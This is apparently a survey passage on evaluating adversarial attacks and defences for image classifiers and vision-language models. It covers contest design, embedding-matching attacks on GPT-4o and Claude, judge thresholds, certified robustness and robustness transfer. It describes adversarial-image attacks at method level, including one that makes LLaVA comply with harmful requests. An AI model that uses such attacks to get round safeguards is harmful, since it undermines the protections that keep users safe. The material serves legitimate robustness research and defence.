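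### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge

Brown, Carlini and colleagues built a contest on the strict rule in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018). A model had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, and attackers could submit any picture. Brown and colleagues wanted a task on which people reliably agree and ordinary networks reach perfect accuracy on random test images, but which nobody could solve with a hand-written program.

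At least three people would label each submission. It would count as a bird only if all of them said that it definitely contained a bird and definitely no bicycle. The bird would also have to be real, not a toy or a painting, and fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. If anyone was unsure, the organisers would reject the picture. This rule would exclude some genuine model errors, but the attacker could submit a clearer version, and defenders would have little room to dispute the pictures that passed, though they could still appeal to a review board.

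The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. A defence was broken if the model mislabelled even one accepted picture. Abstaining on an attacked picture was not penalised. To rule out a model that always abstains, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean pictures and allowed abstention on the rest. Attackers would get the code and the weights. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money. Each team could submit only ten attacks a day, because people had to look at every one.

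The first stage was a warm-up with three fixed attacks: two pixel attacks that use only the model's outputs, and a search over rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues expected some defences to pass it without being robust, and they wrote one to demonstrate this. Their defence added a little random noise to the image and rounded the output probabilities to 0 or 1. Both pixel attacks failed completely, because the noise kept moving the decision boundary that one tried to follow and the rounding removed the signal that the other used to estimate gradients.

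The scoreboard on the *unrestricted adversarial examples* GitHub page lists an undefended network with 92.2% accuracy under rotations and shifts but 1.6% and 4.0% under the pixel attacks. A defence based on TRADES, a form of adversarial training, scored between 95% and 100% in January 2019. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) shows pictures from one of the pixel attacks on such a model, and the altered bicycles have visible features of birds. Three labellers might well not all agree that such a picture definitely contains no bird.

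In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every warm-up attack. According to an April 2020 status note preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing as of December 2025, and the contest apparently never opened. Its design is still a useful example of how to check labels, but its only results come from fixed attacks, and the organisers had shown that a defence can easily beat these without being robust.

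### Why a shorter embedding distance is not yet a success

Embedding-matching attacks usually stay within a pixel budget, so people can still see the source image. Deciding whether the attack has worked is harder. The search minimises a distance between embeddings, but a drop in that distance does not by itself show that the attack succeeded.

Moving an image's embedding closer to the target's does not necessarily change a classifier's answer. Suppose the source's embedding lies at 0 on a line, the target's lies at 10, and the classifier changes its answer at 7. An attack that moves the image to 6 cuts the distance to the target by 60% but leaves the answer unchanged. If the classifier changed its answer at 3, a 40% cut would be enough. The distance is also measured with the surrogate encoder, and a commercial model's encoder may respond very differently to the same pixels.

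In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, which introduced M-Attack, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of matching a source image to a target image, using whole pictures or random crops. Matching whole pictures gave the highest embedding similarity but the lowest success rate on the vision-language models they attacked, so choosing a method by embedding similarity would have selected the worst one. They suggest that the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates.

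In an analysis of failed attacks, some models called the altered picture "blurry" or "abstract". Such vague answers made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0 for three earlier attacks. In these cases, the perturbation disturbed the model without conveying the target. That may count as a success if the goal was any wrong description, but not if the goal was a specific one.

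A targeted attack, which must make the model's answer resemble the target's description, can succeed much less often than an untargeted one, which only has to make the answer differ from the source's. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used M-Attack for both in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. On Claude 3.5, its success rate was 3.5% when targeted and 53.2% when untargeted. On GPT-4o, the rates were 57.6% and 91.7%.

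### How the threshold changes the result

Most of the success rates on commercial models given earlier rest on a similarity score from an AI judge. Wang, Ma and colleagues (May 2026) print the instructions for this judge in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. The judge should ignore fine detail and should not lower the score much for extra information in one description that does not contradict the other. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.8 to 0.9 means the same subject with highly related descriptions.

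Wang, Ma and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, as earlier papers did, but they also report results at stricter thresholds. The table gives success rates over 1,000 pairs for M-Attack and their own method, PRAF-Attack, with a pixel budget of 16/255.

| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 92.5% | 23.0% | 60.8% |
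| 0.6 | 47.8% | 81.4% | 9.8% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 73.7% | 6.5% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 54.3% | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 20.6% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o drops from 22.4% to 6.4% when the threshold for counting a success rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the images and answers are the same. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes 203 of M-Attack's 681 successes on GPT-4o and more than half of its successes on GPT-5.4.

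The threshold also affects how methods compare. PRAF-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 1.4 times M-Attack's at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.2 times at 0.9. In the same study, MPCAttack leads M-Attack-v2 by four points at 0.5, but M-Attack-v2 leads by 1.2 points at 0.8, a difference small enough to be chance.

Two controls would help to choose a threshold, since none is correct by itself. The first is the score between two descriptions of the unaltered target by the same model. Their wording will differ, so this score shows how high a perfect attack could reach. If such pairs often score below 0.9, the bottom row of the table is too strict. The second is the score between descriptions of the unaltered source and the unaltered target. It gives the lower limit, because related pictures start out partly similar.

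Results from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same attack and model. Li, Zhao and colleagues, who designed M-Attack, reported a targeted success rate of more than 90% on GPT-4o, while Li, Xu and colleagues reported 57.6% and Wang, Ma and colleagues 68.1%. Different image pairs, judges or versions of GPT-4o could each explain part of this gap. Li, Zhao and colleagues had also complained that scoring was subjective, and they added a partly automatic measure that looks for keywords in the model's answer.

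### Yes/no questions and open descriptions

An attack's measured success depends as much on the question put to the model as on the threshold. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested three models with two questions about the same attacked pictures. The first question was whether the image was a photo of its true label, and "No" counted as a success for the attack. The second was what the main object was, and a separate judge, Claude 3.5, checked whether the answer matched the true label or a synonym. The rates below are for the paper's strongest attack on 100 pictures.

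| Model | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 91% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 75% |

The attack succeeded more often with the open question than with the yes/no question on two of the models, and less often on the third, so no fixed correction converts success rates from one format to the other. A yes/no question names the right answer, which may lead a model to agree with an answer it would not have given unaided. Qwen2-VL, the third model, may have been readier to say "No".

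A model can also be marked wrong on an open question when it recognized the picture correctly. ImageNet's labels are often narrow, such as a particular breed of dog, and a judge may not accept "a dog" as a match. The model may also name a different object in the picture. Liang and colleagues' table does not report results for the same questions on unaltered photographs, so readers cannot separate these cases from the effect of the attack. This is less of a problem when comparing attacks, because every attack is tested with the same questions, and the ranking in their study was similar under both types of question.

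A single yes/no question is an even weaker test of a targeted attack, so Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's four-question test covers both the target and the source.

### How far to trust AI judges

Two audits from 2026 compare AI judges with people and reach very different results. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March, covers attacks that try to make language models give harmful answers. It compares judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and finds that they are, on average, only slightly better than chance under typical attack conditions, and that they substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. Such judges usually score well when tested on a fixed set of ordinary answers, but attacks produce unusual ones.

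*SynChain* (August 2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that operate computers, reports that its judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 cases. The people did not know the judge's verdicts. In all four disagreements, the judge wrongly counted the attack as successful. The paper found no significant bias (p = 0.125), but this is weak reassurance because the test cannot give a lower p-value with only four disagreements.

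The tasks probably explain most of the difference. *SynChain*'s judge had logs and files that showed what the agent had done, while a judge of harmful text has to decide whether an answer is really harmful. Comparing two short picture descriptions seems closer to *SynChain*'s easier task, but neither audit tested judges on such comparisons.

A tester can correct for a judge's errors by having people check a sample. Let $s$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge reports $m = sp + f(1 - p)$, so

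$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, a reported rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 47%, but a reported rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of 6%. The same judge can therefore be adequate for a strong attack but badly misleading when the attack is weak or the model is robust.

The correction assumes that $f$ is the same for every attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that it may not be, because a new attack can raise its measured success by producing more answers that the judge gets wrong. People therefore need to check a random sample of all the answers, not just the successes, for each attack and each model.

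### Proofs over semantic parameters

A search over colours or angles can miss one that fools the model, so a failed search does not prove robustness. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the attack fails at 30 degrees and at the next angle, 30.00009, some angle in between could still fool the classifier. By contrast, a computer can try every whole-pixel shift and square patch on a small image, because their number is limited.

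For continuous changes, Mohapatra and colleagues look for a proof. Let $g(x, \varepsilon)$ be the image after a change of size $\varepsilon$, such as a rotation by that angle, and let $f_j$ be the score for class $j$. The aim is to find the largest $\delta$ for which the original class $c$ always keeps the highest score:

$$\min_{\|\varepsilon\| \leq \delta}\ \min_{j \neq c}\ \big[f_c(g(x, \varepsilon)) - f_j(g(x, \varepsilon))\big] > 0.$$

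Their method writes $g$ as extra layers at the front of the network. For brightness and contrast, $g(x, \varepsilon_b, \varepsilon_c) = \min(\max((1 + \varepsilon_c)x + \varepsilon_b,\, 0),\, 1)$, which ordinary network components can compute. An existing verifier for norm budgets can then treat $\varepsilon$ as the input, so the norm is taken over one or two numbers with clear meanings instead of thousands of pixels.

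The extra layers prove robustness to much larger hue shifts than a pixel verifier can when it is given only the range of values each pixel takes as the hue changes. Such a verifier allows each pixel's hue to change independently, so it must cover a vast number of pictures that no single hue shift produces. For one CIFAR-10 network, it proved robustness to an average shift of only 0.2 degrees on the colour wheel. The extra layers raised this to 21 degrees, and dividing the hue range into smaller parts raised it to 58. A grid search found the first errors at 87 degrees on average, so the true average limit lies between 58 and 87 degrees.

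Rotation is harder to verify because the verifiers that Mohapatra and colleagues use cannot prove something about a set of pictures without also proving it about every blend of them. Blending two rotated copies produces a double exposure rather than a rotated picture, and over a wide range of angles the blends can look like another class. They therefore had to prove the result in half-degree steps, each divided into 100 parts. For one network on handwritten digits, the proof covered rotations up to 46 degrees on average, and a grid search found errors starting at 51 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 15 and 38 degrees, which leaves more than half of the range up to 38 degrees undecided.

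These proofs are also limited in scope. The CIFAR-10 networks were small and only 60% to 70% accurate on clean images, and the tests used 200 images with randomly chosen target labels. The method needs a formula for each change, and the only continuous changes combined were brightness and contrast. The same idea could in principle cover latent-space attacks, since a generator is also a function from a few numbers to a picture. But the verifier would have to handle the whole generator as well as the classifier.

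People have to decide which range of a parameter, such as rotation angle, preserves the label before verifying a classifier over that range. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same does not show that it should stay the same. For example, a classifier that still answers "6" after the image is rotated 180 degrees is stable but wrong, because the image now shows a 9.

### The standards side by side

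Activation perturbations need their own checks because they produce no altered image for people to label. The tester should compare the perturbation radius with the differences between activations of real images, and the damage with that caused by random perturbations of the same size.

| | Pixel-bounded | Embedding-matching | Latent-space | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits to state | Norm and budget | Norm, budget, surrogate encoders and layers matched | Generator, range of codes and number of attempts | Layer, norm and radius |
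| Label check | A small budget is usually enough | The same, with human checks at larger budgets | Human labels for every picture counted as a success | Impossible without an image |
| Baseline | Accuracy on clean images | Answers about the unaltered source and target | Unattacked generated images and random codes from the same range | Random changes of the same size |
| Success | Wrong label | The attacked model's answers match the target, by questions and a threshold fixed in advance | Wrong label on a picture that people still give the original label | Wrong output at the stated radius |
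| Test of the search | AutoAttack and adaptive attacks | Several surrogates, and a white-box attack where possible | More attempts and a second search method | More steps and restarts |
| Available proof | Certified radius, often far below the true one | Limit on how far the embedding can move, for specially built encoders | Small networks and a few named parameters | Covers pixel attacks too if the radius includes every activation they can reach |
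| Common misreading | Taking a weak attack for a robust model | Counting a shorter distance or a lenient score as success | Counting a changed label as an error | Treating a vector that no image produces as a threat |

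## Whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another

Robustness to small pixel changes carries over to some embedding-space attacks by definition. An embedding-matching attack with a budget of 4/255 searches the same images as an ordinary pixel attack with that budget, so it cannot change the label if the classifier is robust at 4/255. But it may still move the embedding a long way in directions that the classifier ignores, and so mislead another system that uses the embedding. Semantic attacks, such as recolouring a car or ageing a face, mostly produce images outside the pixel budget, so only experiments can show whether robustness carries over to them.

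### Attacks that the training did not include

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 models and tested them with eight kinds of attack. Six represented attacks a defender had not foreseen. One limited the $\ell_1$ norm of the perturbation, one warped the image, and one changed the frequency coefficients stored in a JPEG file. The other three added fog, snow or a striped texture, with the attacker choosing the pattern that did the most damage.

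Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues scored a model $M$ against attack $A$ relative to specialised training:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator adds up the model's accuracy at six sizes of the attack. The denominator adds up the best accuracies reached by training a standard network against that attack. A score of 50 therefore means the model has half the accuracy a defender could have reached by knowing the attack in advance.

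On 100 ImageNet classes, an undefended network averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks. Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 raised this average to 42.3. Larger training budgets lowered it, to 31.8 at 32/255, even though the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of the decline, since clean accuracy fell by about a ninth between budgets of 8/255 and 32/255, while the average over unforeseen attacks fell by a quarter. Training against $\ell_2$ perturbations produced a higher peak average of 50.7.

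Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh given a threefold improvement, but the average may overstate how much pixel training helps against unforeseen attacks, because the $\ell_1$ and JPEG attacks resemble the attacks used in training more than fog or warping does.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines what makes robustness carry over, using 1,440 training runs on six small datasets. Each run started with a pretrained network and trained it against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. The networks were also tested against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and random corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, even though transformers and adversarially pretrained networks are increasingly popular. Adversarial pretraining was the best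 choice only when further training was limited. The benchmark did not test semantic attacks, which are the harder case.

### Training against a perceptual distance

If training against one norm protects mainly against that norm, a defender could train against a broader set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm in adversarial training with LPIPS, the learned distance between images. The budget then limits distance in an embedding, while the attacker still changes pixels. Projecting onto such a budget is difficult, so their strongest attack instead maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty that is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. They trained with a faster, less exact version of this attack.

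They chose LPIPS because it puts different kinds of change on a similar scale. In a trial with about 14,000 judgements, people saw an original and an altered picture one after the other and said whether they differed. Each attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Pixel norms gave very different values to attacks that people noticed equally often, so a norm budget large enough to cover them all would be too large to train with.

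The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The first five attacks are set to be about equally noticeable. Spatial warping shifts pixels slightly, and recolouring changes colours by a limited amount.

| Attack | Undefended | $\ell_\infty$ training | $\ell_2$ training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
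| $\ell_2$ | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Spatial warping | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Worst of these five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training did best against the five attacks combined, although it used none of them. Nearly all of its advantage over $\ell_2$ training came from the warping and recolouring attacks. On CIFAR-10, it also beat training on several attacks at once. Its accuracy against the worst of four attacks was 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for the other method, and it took a quarter of the training time.

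Perceptual training left the model with only 2.4% accuracy against the strongest attack within the kind of budget it had trained for (last row). The five narrower attacks are easier to resist because each searches a small part of the changes that budget allows. The model therefore became moderately robust to many kinds of small change, but not to the most damaging ones.

$\ell_\infty$ training can protect against small colour changes without protecting against large ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the limited recolouring attack from 0.4% to 54.5%. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, which can shift the hue of the whole picture by any amount, had reduced the accuracy of a network with the same kind of training to 8.4%.

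### Encoders that keep their embeddings stable

The best evidence that robustness carries over comes from image encoders. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained CLIP's image encoder so that no small pixel change could move its embedding far from the original. For each image, their method, FARE, lowers

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

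where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the encoder before this training. The loss uses no labels. It also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their old values, so a vision-language model built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. The whole procedure took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training needed.

A stable embedding protects every task that depends on it. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image embeddings $a$ and $b$ are close, their cosine similarities to any caption embedding $c$ are close too:

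$$|\cos(a, c) - \cos(b, c)| \leq \frac{2\,\|a - b\|_2}{\max(\|a\|_2, \|b\|_2)}.$$

If an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, for instance, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.2. This makes it hard for an attacker to match the embedding to a distant target.

They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially trains the same encoder on ImageNet's labels. Both methods used a budget of 4/255 in training. The first three columns show results for LLaVA, with caption quality measured by CIDEr on COCO photographs. The targeted attack succeeded if LLaVA's output exactly matched one of six chosen strings. The last column shows CLIP's average accuracy over 13 image collections that neither method had trained on.

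| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions at 4/255 | Targeted attack success at 4/255 | Other collections at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 0% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0% | 32.4% |

The targeted attacks ran for 10,000 steps on 25 images per string, so a short search alone does not explain their failure. Untargeted attacks, which aim only to spoil the captions, still did a lot of damage. TeCoA trained only on labels, yet its robustness carried over to captions and unfamiliar image collections almost as well as FARE's. FARE's main advantage was preserving more of CLIP's ordinary performance.

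Some robustness also extended to larger budgets and a different goal. Schlarmann and colleagues ran an attack that alters an image to make the model comply with harmful requests. At 32/255, LLaVA complied with 28 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 16 with FARE. With FARE and an unattacked image, it complied with 13. At 64/255, it complied with 23 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks might lower these estimates of robustness.

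Malik and colleagues later found weaknesses using a stronger attack at 8/255. The attack tries to push the model's output away from several correct captions, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. Average caption quality with FARE fell from 87.6 to 13.0. It fell from 96.1 to 41.6 with an encoder of the same size that had been adversarially trained on image-caption pairs from the web before they connected it to LLaVA. With an encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet labels, it fell from 54.3 to 7.3. Because this last encoder was smaller, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, but it shows that a robust classifier does not necessarily make a good or robust encoder for other tasks.

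Malik and colleagues also found that training the rest of LLaVA on attacked images did not make up for a non-robust encoder. With the original CLIP, this training lowered the caption quality score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero. In their most robust model, the visual features of attacked and clean images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for the original CLIP.

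These results support the view that training a model to resist pixel attacks also helps it resist embedding-matching attacks, provided that the training stabilises the embedding and the attacker keeps to a similar pixel budget. The evidence is indirect, because the attacks tried to change the models' text rather than match a target's embedding. The attacks were also limited by a pixel norm, so the results do not show whether the models resist changes of pose or shape.

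### Changes of shape and texture

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, tested semantic changes at different levels of detail. They perturbed the activations inside BigGAN, whose early layers mostly control objects' overall appearance and whose later layers control texture and fine detail. They gradually raised the limit on the perturbation until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. A person who did not know the study's purpose then checked the images, and Dunn and colleagues excluded those that no longer showed the original class.

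The table gives the average size of perturbation that caused the error, so larger numbers mean more robustness. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ training | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ training | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
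| EfficientNet-B4, undefended | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Only the column for the first six layers supports Dunn and colleagues' description of pixel training as counterproductive for semantic robustness. In that column, the pixel-trained networks failed at about a third of the perturbation size that the undefended ResNet-50 withstood. In every other column, they were far more robust than the undefended network. The training helped most in the last six layers, possibly because changes to fine texture fall inside or near the pixel budget.

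Their explanation for the first column is that ordinary networks rely mostly on texture, whereas pixel training makes a network rely more on large-scale features. That training doesn't test whether the network uses those features sensibly. If the network has learned to associate a certain skyline with volcanoes, for example, pixel training makes the association easier for an attacker to exploit.

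The perturbation sizes are rough. An attacker who can perturb all the layers could copy the attack on the middle six, yet three of the four classifiers withstood larger perturbations when all the layers could be attacked, so the search must have missed smaller perturbations. The difference in the first column is large and appears for both pixel-trained networks, but it comes from only two networks and one person's labels. On MNIST, pixel training neither helped nor harmed robustness to large-scale changes.

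### Training on semantic changes to faces

A defender can also train on semantic changes directly. Shapira and colleagues did this for face recognition with StyleAT, which trains the model on clean photographs, faces altered by a faster, three-step version of their 30-step BoundStyle attack, and altered faces with added pixel perturbations of up to 24/255.

They also trained a version without the pixel perturbations, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet on the LFW photographs. The training did not include DiffPrivate, which alters faces with a different kind of generator.

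| Attack and budget | Undefended | Face edits only | Face edits and pixel perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Training on face edits made with BoundStyle improved accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points against BoundStyle and by 4 to 8 points against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. Adding pixel perturbations to the training made almost no difference against BoundStyle but improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by another 7 to 9 points, which fits the earlier evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on faint noise. At the two largest budgets, the pixel perturbations contributed more of the gain against DiffPrivate than the face edits did.

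This is good evidence that pixel training adds little to a model that has already trained on semantic changes, but weaker evidence about pixel training alone, which Shapira and colleagues did not test. They point instead to a defence trained on conspicuous patches, which lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to six points. However, patches are very different from small perturbations. The gains were also smaller on the VGG-Face photographs, at only 0.7 points for the ResNet at BoundStyle's largest budget. People recognised only a third of the faces at that budget, so greater robustness there may not be desirable.

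### Robust classifiers and human categories

A semantic attack succeeds when a model labels a clear picture differently than a person would. Reznik and colleagues looked for such failures in four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. All four had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255 and had between 42% and 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at that perturbation size.

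The procedure made each picture as follows:

1. Choose two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and a different class for each, such as "lion" for $f$ and "race car" for $g$.
2. Search BigGAN's input for a picture $x$ that makes both classifiers confident in their assigned classes, by minimising $-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$. The search is evolutionary and uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it.
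3. Repeat from different starting points and keep the three pictures on which the classifiers disagree most confidently.

Six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two assigned classes and stating how sure they were. Ten people judged each picture.

Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to target it: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or where people said they were certain.

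These numbers look worse for the classifiers than they are. The two targeted classifiers disagree on every picture and the person has to choose one of their answers, so exactly one classifier matches the person. Each of the four classifiers appeared equally often, so their average had to be 50%. Two classifiers that agreed with people on 99% of ordinary pictures would still average 50% on pictures chosen because the two disagree.

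The individual scores could still vary, however. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. In the actual results, no classifier stood out, and Swin-L, the most robust of the four, did no better than ResNet-101, the least robust.

Better evidence of a gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the search picked pictures that divide robust classifiers rather than people. Among the 17, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, but with so few models a correlation would have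 to be around 0.5 or more to be significant.

The study did not test undefended networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training made the classifiers more like people or less. Other experiments that Reznik and colleagues cite suggest that it makes them more like people. When Golan and colleagues made digits and small photographs on which an undefended and an adversarially trained model disagreed, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one. Feather and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues altered images to control the internal representations or outputs of robust networks, and the changes also affected what people saw. Similar images affected activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, and a 2026 study found that images made with robust networks controlled this activity more strongly than images made with ordinary ones.

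The two sets of findings are compatible. Adversarial training against pixel-bounded attacks makes a network less sensitive to changes that people ignore, so the changes that still affect it are more likely to be meaningful to people. But this training constrains the network's outputs only near natural photographs, and the generated images can be far from any such photograph.

### Which transfers the evidence supports

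*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to changing attacks, notes that there is little theory about which other attacks a given defence will cover. It also notes that most work on unforeseen attacks concerns imperceptible changes, although a later test suite contains 18 attacks outside the usual norm budgets. Experiments suggest that robustness carries over best to attacks whose changes are similar in size and fineness of detail to those used in training.

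| Training | New attack | Does robustness carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | Other pixel norms | Partly, and further from $\ell_2$ than from $\ell_\infty$ training |
| Pixel perturbations, with a stable embedding | Attacks on other tasks that use the encoder, within a similar pixel budget | Yes, though stronger attacks still do much damage |
| Pixel perturbations | Fine texture and small colour changes | Largely |
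| Pixel perturbations | Large changes of shape or colour | No, and robustness to shape changes may fall |
| Perceptual distance | Several kinds of small change | Yes, but not to the strongest perceptual attack |
| Semantic changes to faces | Semantic changes made by another generator | Modestly |
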